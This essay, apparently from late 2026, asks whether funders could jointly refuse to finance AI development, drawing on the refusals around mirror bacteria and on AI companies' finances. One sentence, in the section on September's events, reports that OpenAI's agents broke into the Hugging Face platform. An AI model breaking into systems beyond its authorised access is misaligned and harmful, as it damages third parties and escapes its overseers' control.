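Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all of these molecules are reversed.

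In theory, a mirror bacterium would work exactly like an ordinary one. But immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains that a mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a response. Most antibiotics might not affect it, nor might the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria. It would have less to eat, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness.

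### From grants to refusals

Funders liked the idea of making mirror bacteria at first. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation gave one group $3 million or $4 million (accounts differ) to work towards mirror cells, and public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and attended the meeting, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

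Another funder helped change their minds. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, which had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and they couldn't reassure him either. By early 2024 Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, were worried too.

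That December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported, they recommended that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they won't support it. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that several front-runners in the attempt to create mirror life helped write the report. These researchers were among the people most likely to win the grants they were asking funders not to offer.

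Some funders did what the scientists asked. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it wouldn't finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and in November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". British funders haven't gone as far. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, which distributes most of Britain's public research money, only lists mirror organisms as an example of research that someone could misuse. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires applicants to assess the risks before they start, but doesn't rule out funding the work.

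The largest refusal came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, creating mirror organisms.

International bodies have mostly made recommendations, and no binding international ban on mirror life exists. A statement signed at a biotechnology conference in 2025 said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules. Scientists met again in Singapore in late September. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in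 The Straits Times, includes two suggestions from the local hosts, that orders for synthetic DNA be screened and that Singapore's research funders refuse to fund the creation of mirror life.

These statements are less independent than they look. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Sloan and Open Philanthropy support, sponsored a workshop at the US National Academies. It also staffs a policy group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. The shared funding doesn't make the warnings wrong, but it shows that a joint refusal needs someone to pay for the organising, and that a couple of foundations can pay for it when the field is small.

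### Has the work stopped?

According to Ireland, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe that anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria, and researchers have scaled back or abandoned earlier projects. But work on the bacteria's parts continues, so Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* goes too far in claiming that the scientists halted progress in their field.

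The most disputed part is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins much more efficiently than chemists can. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China was working on one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). He thinks it could help make useful drugs and that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Adamala thinks anyone with mirror ribosomes could go on to make a living mirror cell fairly easily.

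Research on ordinary biology is also bringing mirror life closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, announced SpudCell, which they had assembled from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell has normal handedness, but Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) explains that one way to create a mirror organism is to learn how to build a normal cell from scratch and then build the reversed version. The other way is to convert an existing cell bit by bit. George Church of Harvard, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, has altered how cells assemble proteins so that the proteins can include non-standard building blocks, which could help with such a conversion.

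So funders have refused to pay for the last step, while they and others still pay for many of the earlier ones. That earlier work may make the last step quite cheap if someone decides to take it in 2040. AI researchers benefited from the same catch-up after the funding cuts of the 1970s.

Some scientists doubt that refusal is needed. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and wouldn't survive well. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) reported a complaint that the warning included too little about how immune systems might respond and how many drugs doctors could try. Others point out that some sugars on the surface of cells come in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both.

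These doubts are reasonable, and cheap experiments on mirror molecules could settle some of them. But a funder doesn't need to be sure of the danger to refuse, because refusing would avoid a catastrophe if Esvelt is right and mean missing an interesting experiment if Ellington is right.

### Why agreement was easier than it would be for AI

Budget size doesn't explain the difference, since the 2019 grant for mirror cells was about as large as DeepMind's first funding round in 2010. Both fields were also tiny, and most scientists thought success was decades away.

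But the National Science Foundation would have got scientific papers for its money, whereas Founders Fund got shares that it sold at a large profit three years later. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says its authors can think of no beneficial application for mirror bacteria. People who want mirror drugs can make the molecules without making the organism, so a funder can refuse the dangerous project and still pay for the profitable one. This is much harder with AI, because the ability to do most intellectual work is both what worries people and what customers would pay for.

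Refusing early also helped. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts put mirror life ten to thirty years away. No company sells mirror bacteria, no investor owns shares in such a company, and no government depends on the bacteria. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, would reduce the value of what they already own if they stopped funding it.

Mirror life research also involved few laboratories, mostly dependent on public or charitable money, so a handful of scientists could persuade one another in person. AI researchers had a similar opportunity in 2010, but several of the people most afraid of AI decided that they should build it before somebody worse did. This displacement argument doesn't obviously apply to mirror life, because a mirror bacterium made by a careful laboratory would offer no protection against one made by a careless laboratory.

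That could change if someone finds a use for the organism. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. The UN's advisers, quoted by BBC Science Focus, expect further progress to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, which would let more people attempt it. Mirror life would then be more like AI, and funders would find it much harder to keep refusing.

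### What holds a refusal together

Funders first have to agree on what to refuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, thinks it should be easy to agree not to fund research that aims directly at creating mirror life. The disagreement is over the research leading up to it. Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if the makers never put it into a cell.

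AI investors would have an even harder time drawing a line. They might refuse to fund any model whose training uses more than a certain number of calculations, as the European Union does when it decides which models need extra rules. But a fixed limit gets weaker over time. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, then two years bring three halvings:

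(1/2)³ = 1/8

A developer could then match a forbidden model with only an eighth of the permitted computing. Investors would have to negotiate a lower limit every year.

Members also have to be able to see who breaks the agreement. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) reports that Church wants to track purchases of the materials needed for mirror life. This would extend an existing system, since gene synthesis companies already screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Under the American policy, scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project falls under the ban, and a review body can check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

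Start-ups often announce their funding rounds, which may make direct investments in AI easier to watch. But a pension fund that promises not to finance AGI may still put money into a venture fund that does, or own shares in Google. Members of the agreement would have to decide whether such indirect investments count, and many wouldn't know what they owned.

The agreement also needs a penalty for those who break it. American scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, which is a serious threat to most biology departments. However, the rules don't forbid private funding. The CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules, says universities with federal funding must report dangerous research that others pay for, but stopping all of it would take a new law. A company that never takes federal money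 has little to fear, and a charity that breaks its own promise risks little more than embarrassment.

Finally, the agreement needs enough members, including any funder who could replace the rest, because one enthusiast can keep a project going even when most funders refuse. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that some scientists may still pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risks or want a weapon. They recommend involving China from the beginning, since an agreement only among America's allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. The new American policy makes involving China a little harder, because it also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it gave China as an example.

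### Pledges that wait for others

An investor who is willing to refuse along with everyone else may not want to refuse alone, because she would lose the profit and change very little. A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, deals with this problem. She promises to refuse if enough others make the same promise by a certain date, and otherwise she is free to invest. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea to raise money, charging supporters only if a project reaches its target.

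Suppose ten funders each plan to put $10 million into a company that needs at least $60 million to build its first working system. Nine would sign a pledge and one wouldn't. The result depends on how many signatures the pledge requires:

| Signatures required | Funders who sign | What the ten funders give the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, so the pledge lapses | $100 million |
| 9 | 9 | $10 million |
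| 5 | 5, while four wait for others to sign | $50 million |

If the pledge requires all ten funders to sign, the one holdout can defeat it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, needs all 44 named countries to ratify it, and it still hasn't come into force thirty years after it opened for signature. If the pledge requires only five, each willing funder may hope that five others will sign and leave her free to invest. Requiring nine works best here. Each of the nine willing funders knows that the pledge will lapse without her, so her signature causes $90 million to be withheld instead of $10 million. But nobody knows in advance how many funders are willing, so the organisers have to guess what number to require.

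Now suppose that the tenth funder is rich enough to supply the whole $60 million. If all ten had invested, each would have owned 5% of the company. As the only bidder, she might get 60%. If she expects the company to be worth $300 million in a few years, her profit in each case is:

with nine others: 5% × $300 million − $10 million = $5 million

alone: 60% × $300 million − $60 million = $120 million

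The pledge has cut the company's money by 40%, which may slow it down, but it has also multiplied the holdout's expected profit by 24. One of the nine signers could make the same calculation and break her promise. Even if each signer had put down a $10 million deposit, the threat of losing it would hardly discourage her, and it wouldn't affect a funder who never signed.

Mirror life and AI probably differ most in how much profit the last willing funder can expect. A little embarrassment may be enough to keep her out if she expects no profit, but if she can expect $120 million, the penalty has to be larger than that, and private investors have no way to impose such a penalty on an outsider.

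Some investors might also fear that founders would stop showing them good companies if word got out that they had signed. The organisers could reduce this fear by keeping the names secret until enough investors had signed the pledge.

AI companies have discussed a similar arrangement among themselves. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. His statement had no threshold, date or penalty, so it isn't a pledge, but it follows the same reasoning as a joint refusal by funders.

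### Could competitors legally agree?

The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fear trouble with competition law if they agree to pause. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend their agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous might have to make a similar argument. However, joint safety standards are often legal.

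Investors have some reason to worry too. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest fund managers, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production and raise prices. In August 2025 a judge let most of the case continue, without finding that the firms had done anything illegal. Even so, years in court are expensive. A group of banks that had promised to cut the emissions they financed lost its biggest American members around the time of the lawsuit, and closed in October 2025.

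Foundations that refuse to fund mirror life face much less legal risk than AI investors, because they aren't selling anything and gain nothing when a project closes. An AI investor often owns shares in a competing company that would gain if a project closed. Investors are safest if each decides separately and announces its decision. But this gives up the main advantage of a conditional pledge, which works only because each investor's promise depends on the others'. That dependence also plainly makes the pledge an agreement.

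A government could remove much of the problem. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. An exemption would have to be narrow, since investors could otherwise use a safety pledge to cut off a rival's funding or to buy shares cheaply.

### Making an investment shameful

Moral stigma can spread a refusal without any agreement, so it raises fewer concerns under competition law. If enough people come to see AI research as shameful, investors may avoid it to protect their reputations, and so may researchers, suppliers, banks and landlords. Supporters of this idea think rich families may be especially sensitive to stigma because they plan for their grandchildren and care what their friends think.

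Stigma seems to have worked quite well for mirror life. Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have been the first to notice the risks. A young biologist who wanted to build mirror bacteria today would have trouble finding a supervisor, let alone a grant.

Stigma is likely to work less well on AI investors. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and most people find it hard to despise a company whose product they use. Tobacco companies have been stigmatized for decades and still attract shareholders. Stigma can also fade. He Jiankui went to prison for creating gene-edited babies, yet investors were backing embryo-editing companies about six years later.

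Staff may be easier to shame than investors. The Irish Times reports that workers at several AI companies urged their executives to pause after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic in September 2026. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". He didn't say he would stop investing, and two months later Anthropic sold its shares without trouble. Stigma also affects conscientious people first, and if they leave, more of the companies' remaining staff and investors will be people who don't care.

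### Paying, but on conditions

Investors who won't refuse could still set conditions on their money. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers, auditors, customers and investors could push AI companies to be safer. Investors would do this through due diligence, the checks they make before investing. For these checks to work, companies would have to disclose information in a standard form so that investors could compare them. The paper suggests standardising information on subjects including how a company allocates its computing power, how it intends its models to behave and how it tests them against attack.

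Tomei and colleagues use a simple formula for what a risky investment is worth to an investor:

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

Here E is the average return she expects, σ is how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much she dislikes that variation. If E is $300 million, σ is $400 million and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth $100 million to her. If an audit then shows that the company hasn't tested its model properly and could face huge lawsuits, σ might rise to $600 million. The investment would then be worth nothing to her, so she would either decline or insist on better testing.

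Due diligence based on this formula counts the investor's own gains and losses but, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm to other people unless somebody adds it. A shareholder normally can't lose more than she invested, however much damage the company does. So she has reason to worry about a data leak that would bankrupt the company, but a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost her no more than the bankruptcy. Tomei and colleagues also note that investors worry less about risk when everyone is excited about AI, which is when most of the money goes in.

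Insurance could help, because insurers have to pay for damage their policyholders do to others. When insurers raised their prices for commercial buildings in dangerous areas, some owners installed new roofs to lower their premiums. Investors could require an AI company to insure itself against the harm it might cause. If no insurer would sell a large enough policy at a price the company could afford, investors would have useful evidence about how risky the company is.

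A funder can make its conditions cheaper to accept by helping to pay for safety. Wellcome expects scientists to use less dangerous methods where they can and to report accidents and near misses, and it will pay for training and for staff who manage biological risks. An AI investor could similarly add money that the company may spend only on safety tests, or pay each instalment of its investment after the tests are done.

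A tenth funder can undermine conditions as well as refusals. A founder with several offers will probably take the one with the fewest demands, so investors would do better to agree on the same demands. This is easier than refusing together, since each investor gives up much less by joining. In 2023 about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to encourage the start-ups they fund to look for risks and test their products. The commitments didn't require firms to turn any company down, which is presumably one reason so many signed.

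## Who could still withhold money from AI development in 2026?

Funders can slow a project only if together they supply a large part of its money. Peter Thiel's firm put up about 70% of DeepMind's first round in 2010, so its refusal alone could have hurt the company. By 2026 AI companies were drawing on customers, share sales, loans, chipmakers, government-owned funds and the profits of hyperscalers (companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing power).

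Most of this money goes into data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital expenditure (spending on lasting things such as buildings and machines) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Some of that pays for Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The data centres also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so adding those two companies' computing bills to the total would count many of the same chips twice.

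*Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site, lists Oracle, SpaceX (which owns xAI), CoreWeave and Nebius as smaller spenders. Together they plan to spend about $243 billion, although their financial years don't match.

### Could customers keep the work going?

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figure is unaudited but fairly reliable, because it comes from a stock-market filing. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That figure is less certain because OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts.

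Customers pay AI companies to run existing models, which the industry calls serving. The companies spend part of that income on frontier training, which means building more capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. After marketing and partners' fees, it had nearly $11 billion left. At least $5.9 billion of that went to computing for training, research and its own use of Claude.

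If investors had stopped in June, Anthropic could therefore have kept Claude running and probably continued training models at about the same scale. But it couldn't have paid for all the computers it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, while its revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year.

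Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals unless the supplier breaks the contract. The exception is an agreement to rent Nvidia chips from Musk's company for about $3.1 billion a month, which either side can end at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Without it, the yearly bill would be:

$103 billion − (12 × $3.1 billion) ≈ $66 billion

That is less than Anthropic's revenue, though revenue also has to pay for staff, marketing and smaller computing deals. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, reads the October filing as showing that the company had $131 billion on hand, and the November share sale added about $105 billion. Together, these sums would cover the five deals for more than two years even if customers paid nothing. Refusals by every new investor would therefore take a long time to affect Anthropic, and they would limit the company's growth well before they threatened Claude.

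A customer boycott would hurt much more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, and would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the computers. However, most customers who dropped Claude would probably switch to a rival, in which case AI companies as a whole would lose very little.

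OpenAI depends much more on investors. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, not counting $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, on revenue of $10 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. If investors stopped funding it, it would have to cut its spending by about half once its savings ran out. Interfax-Ukraine reports that only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, so OpenAI could limit free use as well as training.

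### Could the hyperscalers carry on alone?

Google and Meta train frontier models with money from advertising, and for years they could pay for all their computers this way. That changed in 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its business after capital expenditure, and a company with a negative figure has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, gives the figures for the third quarter. The last column shows how much of its capital expenditure each company would have had to cut to manage without outside money or savings:

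| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | 44% |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | 18% |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | none |

The cuts add up to about $45 billion, leaving the four companies with $162 billion to spend in the quarter, compared with the $113 billion they spent a year earlier. So even if every lender and buyer of new shares had refused them, they could have increased their spending by more than 40%. This slightly overstates what they could have spent, because they also have debts to repay and most of them pay dividends.

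Alphabet and Meta have already used some of their financial flexibility. They spent more than $66 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. By the autumn, Alphabet was planning to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

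Lenders may have more influence in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in. (LaC News24 also says the interest rate on next year's borrowing is about 11%, which is hard to believe for companies that lenders consider safe.) Even if Bank of America is right, losing every lender would cut the hyperscalers' spending by only about a seventh.

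Shareholders couldn't easily force deeper cuts, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and Google's two founders hold a narrow majority at Alphabet. A refusal that stopped Google's AI research would have to come from its management, advertisers or search users.

Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies that borrow to build data centres for AI laboratories depend much more on lenders than the hyperscalers do. They don't have an advertising business to fund construction, so they would have to stop building soon after lenders refused. The hyperscalers could take over some of the sites, presumably at a low price.

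### How much do the largest investors supply?

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the largest private funding round there has ever been. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the main contributions, which this table sets beside two early ones:

| Investor and company | Amount | Share of the round | Compared with the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending |
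|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund in DeepMind, 2010 | £1.4 million | 70% | – |
| FTX in Anthropic, 2022 | $500 million | 86% | – |
| Amazon in OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | 41% | 7% |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | 25% | 4% |
| Nvidia in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | 25% | 4% |

One investor can still supply a quarter or more of a company's funding round, but only a small part of what the industry spends. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, but only $15 billion of that was upfront, and the other $35 billion depended on OpenAI meeting certain conditions.

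SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, says its latest commitment of $30 billion brought its total investment in OpenAI to about $65 billion. That $30 billion would cover OpenAI's losses for roughly eight months at the third-quarter rate, and it would be hard to replace in a bad market. When OpenAI sought more money in the autumn, SoftBank, four well-known American investment firms, a large American fund manager and a group from the United Arab Emirates were together expected to provide at most $20 billion.

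SoftBank also depends on lenders. It took out a $40 billion loan in March 2026, largely to pay for OpenAI shares. Banks could therefore withhold money from OpenAI by refusing to lend to SoftBank.

Amazon and Google have reasons to keep funding Anthropic even if they dislike the risks. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and promised up to $20 billion more. Google invested $12 billion and promised up to $30 billion, of which it paid $10 billion in November. If they withheld the unpaid money, Anthropic would lose up to $40 billion, about six months of its revenue, but they would also hurt their own cloud sales and the value of their stakes. They couldn't vote to slow Anthropic down, because their shares carry no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows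 Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

Chipmakers are in a similar position. Nvidia put $10 billion into Anthropic in November, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. The rest of that $26 billion private sale went to Google and five other companies, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) names as AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. All six are chipmakers or cloud companies that gain when Anthropic buys more computing power.

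Suppliers also sometimes guarantee a customer's debts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders. Without the guarantee, the lenders would probably have charged higher interest or lent less. A supplier that stopped giving guarantees could therefore delay much more spending than it could fund with its own cash, but it would lose sales.

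Government-owned funds supply less money than their publicity suggests. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, invested $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund, invested $3 billion in xAI. These are large sums for a start-up, but each equals less than a week of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

Index funds can hardly refuse, because they have to buy whatever is in the index they follow. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that by the end of the year they will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. Most of that money will help Anthropic only by supporting its share price.

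### What happened after the warning in September?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed. AI stocks around the world fell when markets opened on Monday, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

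An index of American chip companies fell by 6%, Nvidia by 3.5%, and two makers of chip-making machines by 7% and 8%. SoftBank fell by as much as 13.2%. Amazon and Meta lost only a little over 1.4%, which makes sense because a slower race would reduce chipmakers' sales but save customers like them money. These prices are from during the trading day, so some of the losses may have been smaller by the close.

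The investors who sold thought AI companies might buy fewer chips and wanted to sell before the chipmakers' profits fell. They weren't refusing to fund something dangerous. They were responding to the company heads' warning, whereas people who want investors to slow AI want companies to respond to investors. Some investors didn't believe the warning. Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called it "hype and puffery" to cover for slowing growth.

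The larger fall in prices came later, with the Nasdaq index losing more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU. In late October, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell by 12.3% in a day. The company lost about $500 billion in market value, its largest one-day loss. Investors were worried about its spending and slower growth in its search business. Technology shares fell again after the elections in early November, when investors expected the new Congress to restrict the industry. Shareholders therefore seem to have worried more about costs and politics than about the danger of AI.

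Fundraising got harder. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. The company then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine later reported that it had raised $15 billion.

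The lower valuation did OpenAI little harm. Investors received 1.6% of the company for $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, when they would have received 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. Failing to raise the other $10 billion to $15 billion was more serious, since that money would have covered three or four months of losses. This was one of the few clear cases in 2026 of investors giving a leading AI company less than it asked for, mainly because they doubted they would make a profit.

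Anthropic went ahead with its listing, selling shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Investors had expected a valuation of roughly $2 trillion before the market fell, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. By early November, some were talking about $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% higher on the first day and then fell by 6% to 9% during the second.

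Investors can move money from one part of the industry to another. Altimeter Capital, one of the buyers, had reduced its investments in chips and data centres but had asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, its largest request ever, according to its head, Brad Gerstner.

In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, citing safety, soon after the company's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. If safety was the real reason, this is a rare case of a company turning away investors who wanted to buy. But a listing would also have forced OpenAI to publish its losses in a falling market, and the company soon asked private investors for money instead.

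Plans for spending on computers barely changed. In July the four hyperscalers expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026, and by the end of October the top of that range had fallen by $5 billion. Fitzgerald explains that Microsoft lowered its forecast because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, while Meta raised the bottom of its range. Amazon said it would spend considerably more in 2027. Anthropic increased its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two versions of its filing.

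Training can slow down even while spending rises. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It could use the same computers to serve customers, who wanted more than it could supply. Share prices and computer orders are therefore poor measures of how fast frontier models are improving.

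### Why did Anthropic accept Gulf money?

Companies can also refuse funders, and Anthropic tried to for a while. In 2024, when FTX's administrators were selling its shares in Anthropic, the company ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. But in July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

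Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about this. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

He still wanted investors to have no control over the company. He also continued to oppose building very large training data centres in the Gulf, because a government can seize computers on its own territory. He recognised the remaining danger that a company hoping for more money might avoid offending the people who could provide it.

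His reasoning was much like that of Anthropic's first backers. He would have preferred all the American companies to keep their distance from Gulf governments, but they hadn't, and he thought Anthropic would lose a lot by being the only one to refuse. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had already invested in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and MGX followed in February 2026.

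The memo is strong evidence that competition can weaken a company's limits on who may fund it. But Anthropic may not have needed the money. American investors and cloud companies supplied most of what it raised afterwards, so it might have kept its old rule and grown slightly more slowly. Its earlier refusal had only left more Gulf money for competing AI companies.

### What if only American investors refused?

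China's government and technology companies can pay for AI without American investors. In February 2025 the internet company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, mostly from its own income. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised American companies in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and took no outside money for years. By October 2026 it was close to raising $12 billion, Nairametrics reports. The state set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies in 2025 and has a much larger one for chips.

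US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies are a rough test of whether withholding money can stop AI development. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models, including any that use more than 10^25 calculations in training. Several American venture firms had separated from their Chinese branches before then. Chinese AI companies still raised money, and two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

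The ban may still have had some effect. DeepSeek's $12 billion is a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March, and Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, compared with Amazon's $220 billion. Chinese companies might have spent more with American backing. But American limits on chip exports have probably held them back more, because money is of little use to companies that can't buy the best chips.

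If American investors refused to fund American companies, the effect would depend on who joined in. If pension funds, banks and venture firms stopped but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft continued, OpenAI would have to shrink or sell itself to one of them, and Anthropic would grow more slowly. Those four companies could still outspend Chinese companies many times over. The United States would keep its lead, with fewer companies at the frontier.

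If the hyperscalers stopped too, nobody else could fill the gap quickly. The four companies spend more than $700 billion a year, while SoftBank and the Gulf funds have invested tens of billions of dollars in AI. Chinese laboratories could then catch up with the existing American models in perhaps a year or two. Going further might take them longer than people expect, because they learn from their rivals and would have no new American models to copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models.

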